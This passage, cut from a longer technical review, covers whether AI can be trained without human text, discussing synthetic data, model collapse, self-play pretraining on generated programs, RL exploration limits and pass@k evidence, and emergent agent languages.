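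Even a large error in the estimated size of the stock would change the date it runs out by only a few years. At 2.7-fold growth a year, a dataset the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix (5.9 trillion tokens) would reach 300 trillion tokens in about four years. A stock ten times larger would last only 2.3 years longer.

Running out of human text would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a developer with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could keep adding parameters and gain the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the benefit levelled off. Epoch AI says images, video and audio might expand the stock tenfold or more, though nobody knows whether models would learn as much from them as from text. Developers can also repeat their text, but *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) notes that returns diminish after a few passes.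 It estimates that after the next hundredfold increase in compute, web text would cover only about 10 percent of what the usual scaling rule calls for.

### Getting more out of existing text

Models can write enough tokens. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The harder problem is generating tokens from which a model can learn something it couldn't learn from the original text.

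The simplest method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites each web page in another style, such as an encyclopedia entry or a set of questions and answers, and developers train on both versions. Pratyush Maini and colleagues reported in 2024 that this made pretraining on noisy web text about three times faster. The rewritten page contains no new facts, but a second wording helps because models learn facts slowly from a single one.

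Yang develops two more ambitious methods in his March 2026 thesis. Synthetic continued pretraining is meant to teach a pretrained model the contents of a small, specialised collection of documents. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how they relate in the context of that document. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs, so even a short document can yield a lot of varied text.

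*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2025), the conference paper behind this part of the thesis, expanded a collection of articles and stories from about 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. After training on the expanded text, an 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 56.2 percent of multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them during the test, up from 39.5 percent. Further training on the original documents alone didn't help. However, GPT-4, a much stronger model, generated the synthetic text, so it is hard to say how much a model could teach itself this way.

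Yang's other method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, avoids this problem because it uses no outside model that has been trained to follow instructions. Developers first find pairs of related documents in the pretraining text, such as two articles about the same event. They train a model to write one document of a pair given the other, use it to write new documents from the whole collection, and then pretrain on the original and synthetic documents together. In the team's 2025 paper, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way consistently did better than one that used the same compute to repeat the original text. The gain was up to 60 percent of the gain from training on 20 times as much distinct human text.

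That is a substantial gain from compute alone, with no recurring human input, but more human text would have helped more. Both methods start from documents that people wrote, and neither shows that a developer could repeat the process indefinitely.

### Model collapse

If each generation of models trains on text that the previous generation wrote, errors can accumulate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse.

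Suppose that the human data follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance σ₀², and that a model consists of only two numbers, a mean and a variance. The first model is fitted to n human data points. Each later model is fitted to n points drawn at random from the model before it. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

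A sample's own mean always sits at least as close to its points as the true mean does, so this formula slightly underestimates the spread. On average it gives (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve that produced the points. After g generations, the average variance is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_g^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{g}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 points per generation, each refit removes 1 percent of the variance on average, so after 100 generations an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, is left. Most runs retain less, because a few that retain much more pull up the average. The median run retains only about 13 percent. The usual correction for the underestimate, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the average variance from shrinking. But the median run still falls to about 36 percent, because random errors compound across generations.

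Rare cases disappear fastest. A value at least three standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 370 draws from the original curve. If the variance falls to 37 percent of its original level and the mean stays the same, a value that far from the mean turns up about once in 1.4 million draws. In language, the equivalent would be an obscure fact or an unusual turn of phrase.

The result changes completely if the developer keeps the original 100 points. One option is to train each model on those points plus 100 from the latest model. Another is to accumulate everything, so that each model trains on the human points and all the synthetic points so far. The average variance under accumulation is

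$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_g^2] = \sigma_0^2\prod_{k=1}^{g}\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)$$

The losses now shrink with the square of the generation number, so their total stays small however long the process runs.

| Average variance left, n = 100 | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the data each time | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| Original points plus the latest synthetic ones | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
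| Accumulate all the data | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

After 100 generations of accumulation, human points make up only 1 percent of the data, but they still prevent the collapse. They are initial input, in the sense used earlier. Keeping them stops the later models from getting much worse but adds no new information about the original curve, and no later model in the table improves on the first.

Experiments with language models are consistent with this. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on text generated by its predecessor, the output deteriorated. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10 percent of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that accumulating data avoided collapse in language models and image generators.

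Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for a 2025 study that is probably the most useful test of mixing synthetic and ordinary text. Models trained only on rephrased web text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text. With a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse in many subjects than those trained on ordinary text. In these tests, synthetic text worked best as a supplement to ordinary text.

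The Gaussian example also assumes that nobody checks the synthetic data. A proof checker or a test suite can reject bad output before the next model trains on it, which is why AlphaProof could learn from its own proofs. Ordinary prose about the world has no such check.

### Can a model gain information from its own output?

Collapse is a practical problem, and keeping the old data mostly solves it. A more basic objection is that a model's output can't contain anything the model didn't already have. Information theory has a precise version of this, the data-processing inequality. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the human text, and Z synthetic data that a program computes from Y, with random numbers if it likes. Then

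$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where I(X;Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the text never mentions how tall a certain tree is and gives no clue to it, no amount of rewriting will reveal the answer. The inequality stops applying once Z also depends on something outside the text, such as a measurement of the tree.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, accepts the inequality but argues that a learner mostly needs data that mixes randomness with structure, and that computation can add the structure. A string of random characters has the highest possible information content, but a model can learn nothing useful from it. Bloem illustrates the role of computation with two monkeys. One types on a typewriter and has to get every character of Shakespeare right by luck. The other types at a computer and only has to stumble on a program that prints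 Shakespeare, which is far more likely because a program can exploit the regularities in the text.

Bloem applies this idea by passing random characters through neural networks with random weights. A model trained on the outputs, without any real data, predicted six simple test datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. On some of the datasets, it beat a standard statistical method that predicts each character from the few before it.

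Bloem argues that one kind of training can help with real data in general because real data does not come from every conceivable source. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that all learners do equally well when averaged over every conceivable task. If some computable process produced the data, a predictor that mixes together many such processes will do nearly as well as one that knows the right process from the start. For example, if the mixture gives the true source a weight of 1 in 1,024, it needs at most 10 more bits than the true source to encode a sequence of any length, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A real model can only approximate such a mixture.

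Go shows how computation can help a learner without adding information. The rules determine the best move in every position, so in principle AlphaGo Zero learned nothing that the rules didn't already imply. An observer with unlimited compute could work it all out by brute force, but nobody has that much, so the knowledge in the trained network is very useful. The data-processing inequality doesn't account for how much computation a learner needs, which is most of the difficulty in practice.

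In 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited compute can extract from data. One way to estimate it is to train a model and add up, over each byte of training data, how far the loss is above its final level. On random bytes the loss starts and ends at 8 bits per byte, so the total is zero. On a string of identical bytes the loss falls almost immediately, so the total is tiny. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits to 4 over a million bytes of training, the total is 2 million bits. Because the observer's compute is limited, computation alone can increase epiplexity. However, a model could learn a great deal of structure that doesn't help it predict human text.

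### Pretraining on self-written programs

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) combines Bloem's idea with self-play. Bloem's random networks produce the same kinds of data throughout training, whereas this system learns which data to produce. Unlike in the proposer-solver systems in the previous section, both models start with random weights, and neither trains on natural data.

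The generator writes short programs in a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Its eight basic instructions move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, repeat a block of instructions, and read or write a byte. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts for common patterns. In principle, the language can express any computation. Every string of instructions runs, because the system ignores unmatched brackets, wraps numbers around at 256, and halts programs that take too long. Programs can read random bytes, so one program can produce many different outputs.

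The learner sees only the programs' outputs and learns to predict each byte from those before it, as in ordinary pretraining. One program, for example, starts at 1 and repeatedly adds 2, which produces 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Each round combines new programs, slightly altered versions of successful old ones, and repeats from earlier rounds. The learner takes one training step on the outputs. A method similar to GRPO then makes the generator more likely to write programs that earned a high reward.

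The reward is the most original part of the design. Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict would fail, because the generator could make any output harder by adding random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward outputs that push the learner further in a direction it has already been moving. For program i in round e, with output y_i, the reward is

$$r_i = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y_i;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot \left(\theta_{\lfloor e/2 \rfloor}-\theta_e\right)\right\rangle\right|$$

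The gradient ∇L describes how the learner's weights should change to predict this output better. The difference θ_{⌊e/2⌋} − θ_e is how the weights have changed over the second half of training so far. P_e rescales each weight's change using the training algorithm's step sizes. The angle brackets mean that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the results added.

If a learner's two weights have recently moved by 2 and 0.1, then, ignoring the rescaling, an output with gradient (1.5, 0) scores 3. A gradient of (0, 1.5) is just as large but scores only 0.15, because the learner has made little progress in that direction. An output the learner has mastered scores close to zero because its gradient is close to zero. Random noise should also score poorly, because the weight changes it causes don't add up to progress.

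The team tested variations of the reward by training models with 1 million parameters. The table shows their loss on unseen natural data, in bits per byte. A model that assigned every byte equal probability would score 8.

| Generator's reward | Web text | C code | Images | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with progress since halfway | 5.34 | 4.16 | 5.96 | 2.20 |
| The same rewards, shuffled between programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 7.14 | 3.26 |
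| Alignment with the latest step only | 6.39 | 4.95 | 7.22 | 3.35 |
| Measured fall in the learner's loss | 7.40 | 6.37 | 7.59 | 4.14 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.83 | 7.09 |
| Reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.60 | 10.59 | 11.00 |

The proposed reward is the best of these on all four kinds of data. But on web text, the shuffled version keeps about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs, even though it gives the generator no information about which programs are good. Something else in the procedure must help a lot, perhaps the reuse and alteration of old programs. On images, the shuffled version keeps only about a third of the improvement, so the reward seems to matter more there.

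The score of 5.34 on web text is poor in absolute terms, because predicting from English character frequencies alone gets below 5 bits. Cowsik and colleagues mainly want to show that the loss falls predictably as self-play gets more compute.

### How the results scale

They trained models of several sizes on up to 34 billion tokens of program output each, and averaged the predictions of models with different random starts. For each kind of natural data, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute C and fitted the curve

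$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

E is the level at which the loss would settle, and b determines how quickly it approaches that level. On web text b was 0.123, so ten times as much compute removes about 25 percent of the loss above E. With published exponents for models trained directly on text, the reduction would be 10 to 20 percent.

| Natural data | Exponent b, self-play | Exponent b, published results for direct training |
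|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images, two ways of ordering the bytes | 0.066 and 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

A higher exponent doesn't mean that self-play is a better way to learn about text, because E is different for each method. A self-play model may approach its limit quickly and still have a much worse limit. The published figures also come from other teams' models and data, so the rough agreement is a weak basis for comparing the two kinds of training.

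The comparison with random programs is stronger evidence that the generator learns something. Sampling programs at random from the same language scaled much more slowly. By round 512, self-play had produced programs that generate geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci-like sequences. The team found none of these among 164 million random programs, the equivalent of more than 53,000 rounds.

The learner also picked up some general skills. With enough examples in its input and no further training, it could reverse a string or look up a value in a list of pairs almost perfectly. When the task was to add two numbers, it first copied earlier bytes, then its predictions became uncertain, and after about four examples it began to add the last four binary digits correctly. By eight examples it also got the other four right.

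Cowsik and colleagues trained other models on hand-designed data, using strings from random grammars, which are sets of rules that build phrases out of smaller phrases. These models beat self-play on text and code, which have this kind of nested structure, but lost to it on images, music and speech. A fairly simple human idea about language therefore helped more on text and code than the automated search did, which is awkward for anyone who wants to replace human text.

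People also influenced the self-play runs. The team chose the reward after trying several at small scale. They chose the learning rates and other settings by checking the loss on natural text and DNA, so natural data guided the training even though the models never trained on it. The largest model had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's 32 billion, and could take in about 4,000 bytes at a time. Whether the trends continue at useful sizes is unknown.

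### Contingent information and universal structure

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing two things a model learns from human text. Contingent information consists of facts about a particular world that no computation could derive, such as the name of a country's capital. Universal structure consists of regularities that recur across many kinds of data, such as repetition or the nesting of one phrase inside another.

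The usual formula for a model's loss has a term for the number of parameters N and a term for the amount of data. Cowsik and colleagues split the data term in two:

$$L = E + k_N N^{-a} + k_c D_c^{-\beta} + k_u D_u^{-\gamma}$$

D_c is the effective amount of contingent information the model has received, and D_u is the effective amount of universal structure. The three k's and the exponents are constants. Ordinary text increases both D_c and D_u, but self-play can increase only D_u, so the D_c term becomes a fixed penalty. If D_u grows as a power of the number of training tokens T, the D_u term shrinks as a power of T, which matches the curves the team observed.

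Suppose the two data terms each contribute 1 bit to the loss and γ is 0.3. With 1,000 times as much universal structure, the last term falls from 1 bit to 0.13. The D_c term stays at 1 bit however much compute the developer adds, because only more information about the world can reduce it.

This is a helpful way to think about synthetic data. Rephrasing makes better use of the contingent information in existing text, while generated programs and grammars add universal structure. Sutton's complaint that nobody can synthesise data about other people's minds concerns contingent information. But the formula is still a conjecture, and nobody has measured D_c and D_u separately. Taken literally, it also gives an infinite loss for a learner trained only on program output, because that learner's D_c is zero. In practice, such a learner can pick up a few facts about a dataset from the part in its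 input.

Cowsik and colleagues suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of the improvement from training on more natural data. If so, developers could get that part from compute instead of more natural data. To be worthwhile, this would still need to be cheaper than getting the same structure from human text, which also supplies facts.

### Does generated structure help a model that also reads human text?

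In a small test of this, Cowsik and colleagues continued training the 24.4-million-parameter self-play model on natural data and compared it with the same network started from random weights. The self-play model converged after 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million, and after 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million. It also started ahead on text. However, its lead in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and the comparison excludes the compute spent on self-play.

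*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea more thoroughly, though not with self-play data. Pre-pretraining means training on synthetic data first and human text afterwards. The synthetic data included nested brackets, patterns from simulated grids whose cells change according to a hidden rule, and exercises in looking up earlier values. It also tested computer code, which isn't synthetic.

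Pre-pretraining never reached a lower loss than human text alone when the two had to share a fixed compute budget. This held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, and also when the developers had only 100 million tokens of human text and had to repeat them. But by a standard rule of thumb, that second experiment's budget allowed only about three passes over the text. Earlier research found that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, so the experiment doesn't show which option is better once repetition stops helping.

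Stern and colleagues also found that part of the earlier evidence for pre-pretraining depended on how the model's token embeddings were initialised. They first reproduced a reported 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, from pre-pretraining on the simulated grids. When they made the random initial values of the embeddings much smaller, the models with and without pre-pretraining both improved, but the one without it improved more, and the gap closed.

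Pre-pretraining still had some benefit when its compute was added to the usual amount. It helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of human text, but not with 1 billion. Cowsik and colleagues used between 146 million and 255 million tokens of each type of text or other natural data, so the head start they found could well disappear with more data too. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), cited by Stern and colleagues, reported benchmark gains at larger scales but didn't claim a lower loss.

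Forgetting may be part of the explanation. Models lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once they moved on to human text. Mixing the synthetic data in throughout training prevented this, but the loss on human text still didn't improve significantly. Even when retained, the skills from the synthetic data apparently added little to what the models were learning from human text anyway.

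## Why does training still start from human text and concepts?

Generated programs can teach a model some general structure, but developers still pretrain on human text. One reason is that reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never produces a right answer, because all its attempts earn the same reward. Pretraining on human text makes the first right answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen.

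### The exploration problem

Suppose a question has one correct answer, which is 20 tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A model that picks every token at random finds the answer with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-94}$$

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million graded answers. A trillion runs of that length would still have less than a 1 in 10⁷⁵ chance of a single success. The odds improve very quickly as the model gets better at guessing each token:

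| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the whole answer | Chance of at least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 10⁻⁹⁴ | Effectively zero |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1 in 130,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 65% |

The example overstates the difficulty, because most questions have more than one acceptable answer. But even if a trillion different strings were correct, random guessing would succeed only once in 10⁸² attempts.

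AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because every game of Go, however badly played, gives one side a win to learn from.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that a general version of the problem occurs in a simplified language model. If the starting model does little better than random guessing on a question, and the checker marks only finished answers, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If the checker marks each token as the model produces it, the number grows only linearly. In the example, the model could find each token in at most 50,000 tries, or the whole answer in a million. But marking each token requires a way to determine whether an unfinished answer is on the right track.

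Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the problem directly by training models to produce a particular film quotation. The reward was all-or-nothing:

| Model | Chance of producing the quotation before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
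| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst, because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward.

Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose to nearly 50 percent when it received partial credit for how close its output was to the quotation. On one AIME problem, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 4 percent to only 10 percent with all-or-nothing rewards, but to 92 percent with partial credit. Clay and colleagues conclude that RL can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows, and that the usual failures come from sparse rewards. But their judge gave credit for reaching any of five steps in a solution the researchers already knew, so the reward contained much of what the model would otherwise have had to discover.

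Working out partial credit from the model's own attempts doesn't help if those attempts never succeed. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four RL methods, two of which score unfinished answers by letting the model complete them many times. All four failed on a task that the base model never solved, because every completion scored zero, but they succeeded on a version where the base model's success rate started at about 20 percent.

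With a larger compute budget, reinforcement learning can learn from rarer successes. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on 9 million text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working for good and the player should switch to another. They then calculated the expected number of groups of attempts that would contain at least one win from switching. One run in ten learned to switch when that number was about 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80. When the pretraining puzzles showed the switch in no more than 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it on the normal budget. At 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it when the budget was four to eight times larger.

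More compute can therefore make up for a poor start, but the amount needed rises roughly in proportion to how rare the successes are. This is feasible at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and hopeless at 1 in 10⁹⁴. The pretraining games also came from a scripted player and contained no human text, so a program can supply the initial successes. However, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could write that script only because they already knew how to play the game well.

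### What the base model contributes

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a pretrained model assigns to good answers. It argues that training a model to predict the next token improves coverage as a side effect, and that coverage determines whether later training succeeds.

A model can gain useful coverage early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a 1-billion-parameter model at various points in its pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, RL raised the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2 percent to about 18 percent. Some runs that started this early did not improve at all. On harder competition problems, adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining data increased the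 gain from RL much more than making the model four times larger did.

Having the right material can matter more than having a lot of it. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic problems set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. RL failed to extend the model's reasoning to a context that made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data. When simple examples from that context made up 1 percent, RL could extend the model's reasoning to problems with up to 20 operations.

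Base models also supply habits of reasoning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two 3-billion-parameter models that had identical RL training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 percent and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30 percent.

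Qwen already tended to check its results, abandon approaches that weren't working, set intermediate goals, and work backwards from the target. Llama rarely did any of these. When Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of the four habits, written by another language model, before starting RL, it improved about as much as Qwen. The examples worked just as well when all their answers were wrong, but examples that only left room for longer responses didn't help. Further pretraining on web pages about mathematics, selected and adapted to emphasise the habits, also let Llama match Qwen's improvement.

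So Llama needed to try things like checking its work and starting again often enough for RL to reinforce them when they helped, rather than more correct answers to imitate. The human contribution looks small in that a modest set of examples was enough, but the model that wrote them had learned from human text. The experiment also covered only one game.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more frequent?

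If RL only strengthens what a base model can already do, then human text might limit what a model can learn as well as getting it started. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

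A benchmark score is the average over its problems. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. With a large k it approximates the share of problems that the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented benchmark of two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
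| After RL | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The model has become far more accurate and can solve fewer problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but their base models solved more when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Among the hardest grade-school problems the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer reached by valid reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

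A smaller test agrees. According to *What Broke & Why*, RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64.

The claim that an ability was already in the base model means less than it may seem to, because a language model gives every possible string some probability and would solve any problem with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their base models succeeded within realistic limits of 128 or 1,024 attempts. Even then, raising a success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 is a large practical gain, especially for anyone who can't automatically pick out the one good answer.

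### The replies

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. RL typically samples eight answers to each question. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which would put pass@256 for that question within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. Most training therefore goes to problems that can't raise pass@256 further, while the model's answers become less varied. In one run, between the 5th and 20th passes over the training problems, pass@1 rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent and pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

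Chen and colleagues trained a model only on questions for which all eight of its answers were wrong. GRPO would have learned nothing from these questions, but their method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, which shifts probability towards other answers the model could give. After training, pass@256 was higher than the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also penalises only wrong answers, and reports that its method still beat the base model at k = 512, where standard GRPO fell below it. A model can therefore learn from wrong answers alone, as long as pretraining has made it able to produce some better ones.

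Other replies concern how long a model trains and on which problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that ProRL, a project that ran RL for an unusually long time, kept expanding what its model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of RL depended on problem difficulty. They pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL never improved pass@128 on problems in that range, but RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved it by up to 42 points on harder problems. This could explain much of the disagreement, since pretraining data already covers the standard mathematics benchmarks well.

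Bansal and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning, rather than RL, narrows the model's options. In their experiments, RL straight from the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, and it lowered pass@32 only when it followed supervised fine-tuning. This can't fully explain the results from Yue's team, which also started its mathematics runs from base models. Yue's team also found many of its reversals at values of k well above 32, which Bansal's team didn't test.

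The evidence from agents is promising but weaker than it first appears. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions using a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the base model. It solved five problems that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after three rounds of RL, its search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16, but the base model might catch up with more attempts.

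Adding a few solutions from a teacher seems to extend what a model can solve more reliably than RL alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to just 20 of these problems and then returned to RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

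Yue's team seems right about the standard method on familiar mathematics, but its result doesn't show that RL can never go beyond a base model. RL adds abilities slowly, starting from problems just beyond what the model can already solve, and the usual methods train mostly on other problems. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it's unclear how large the effect is in the strongest systems.

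### Four things human text provides

Besides giving RL a starting point, human text provides facts about the world, ready-made concepts and notation, a language that people can read, and descriptions of what people want. A developer training without human text would have to replace all four, and some would be much harder to replace than others.

Facts about the world are what the previous section called contingent information, so computation alone can't supply them. Interaction can supply some. An agent with a laboratory could measure melting points, but if each took an hour, a million measurements would keep 1,000 instruments busy for six weeks, while copying a published table takes seconds. Other facts, such as laws, names and prices, exist only because people agree on them, and an agent can learn those only from people or from what they have written. Many facts about the past survive only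 as text. Zhai's agent did obtain facts through interaction, but its environment was a collection of paragraphs written by people.

Computation is better suited to finding concepts and notation, because an agent can test whether a concept is useful. AlphaGo Zero, for example, rediscovered standard corner sequences without being taught them. The main difficulty is the amount of search required. If a proof takes 30 steps with 10 plausible options at each, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. A known theorem that replaces 20 of those steps with one leaves 11 steps and 10¹¹ sequences. Mathematicians have spent centuries finding theorems and definitions that shorten proofs in this way. A system without them would have to find its own before it could attempt the problems that interest people today. AlphaProof avoided most of this work by starting from Mathlib and from problems that people had already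 stated.

An agent may not need a language people can read in order to succeed. R1-Zero reasoned in a mixture of English and Chinese, and making R1 keep to a single language slightly reduced its performance. Clay and colleagues explain that developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, partly to stop its language from drifting. This works only because the model already writes in a human language at the start. A system that had never seen a human language would have to learn one from people before it could explain anything to them.

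Descriptions of what people want are probably the hardest human text to replace. Computation alone can't reveal whether people would rather have a shorter report or a more complete one. An agent could ask, but each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. By a common estimate, English text carries about one bit per character, so a million characters, or about two novels, contain about a million bits. Collecting that many bits through one-minute comparisons would take almost 17,000 hours of human work. This comparison is rough because most text isn't about preferences, but an enormous stock of reviews, complaints, contracts and advice already exists.

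Training on human text also means that later feedback takes much less human work. Constitutional AI can use a short list of principles because the model has already learned the meaning of words such as "harmful". Without this training, people would have to convey the meaning of each principle through examples or ratings.

### Languages that agents invent

Researchers have tested whether artificial agents develop communication and concepts without human examples. In a typical experiment, one neural network sees an object and sends initially meaningless symbols to a second network, which has to identify the object. Both networks receive a reward if the second one is right.

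Agents often learn to communicate successfully, but their codes rarely resemble human language. In 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues trained networks to communicate about 64 objects, each with one of four shapes, four colours and four styles. When the networks had plenty of symbols, they handled the objects they had trained on but correctly described only about a quarter of new combinations. They hadn't developed separate, reusable words for colour and shape. The researchers got such words to emerge by giving the answering network only four symbols and removing its memory between turns, which raised the result to about three-quarters.

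Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found in 2018 that networks trained to communicate about photographs could do nearly as well with images of random noise. The networks' symbols apparently referred to low-level visual features rather than concepts like "dog" or "chair". Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs, the reverse of the pattern in human languages, because the reward didn't favour short messages.

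Invented languages contain some general structure. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues pretrained language models on 2 million tokens of agents' messages before training them on small amounts of human text. The pretraining reduced perplexity by 24.6 percent on average across ten human languages. The benefit may not last with more human text, since Stern's team found that other kinds of synthetic pretraining stopped helping as the amount of text increased.

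These experiments suggest that agents easily develop a shared code, but need additional pressure to develop concepts people would recognise. The tasks were tiny, and agents that had to cooperate for years in a rich world might have more reason to develop reusable words. Building such a world would take a lot of work, and the agents still might not divide it into the same concepts as people do.

### A shortcut or the source of generality?

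David Silver regards human data as a shortcut that AI could eventually do without. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge.

There is a good argument that AI could learn without human text. Humanity developed language, mathematics and science without any earlier text to copy, so interaction with the world must be enough in principle. But this took a very long time and the experience of billions of people, so starting from human text may save a great deal of learning. Silver's position looks stronger where human knowledge is limited or mistaken, or may go out of date as AI systems invent new methods.

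Besiroglu and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from AlphaGo Zero, which they say used more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for a much narrower result. They give no figures, but a rough estimate is possible.

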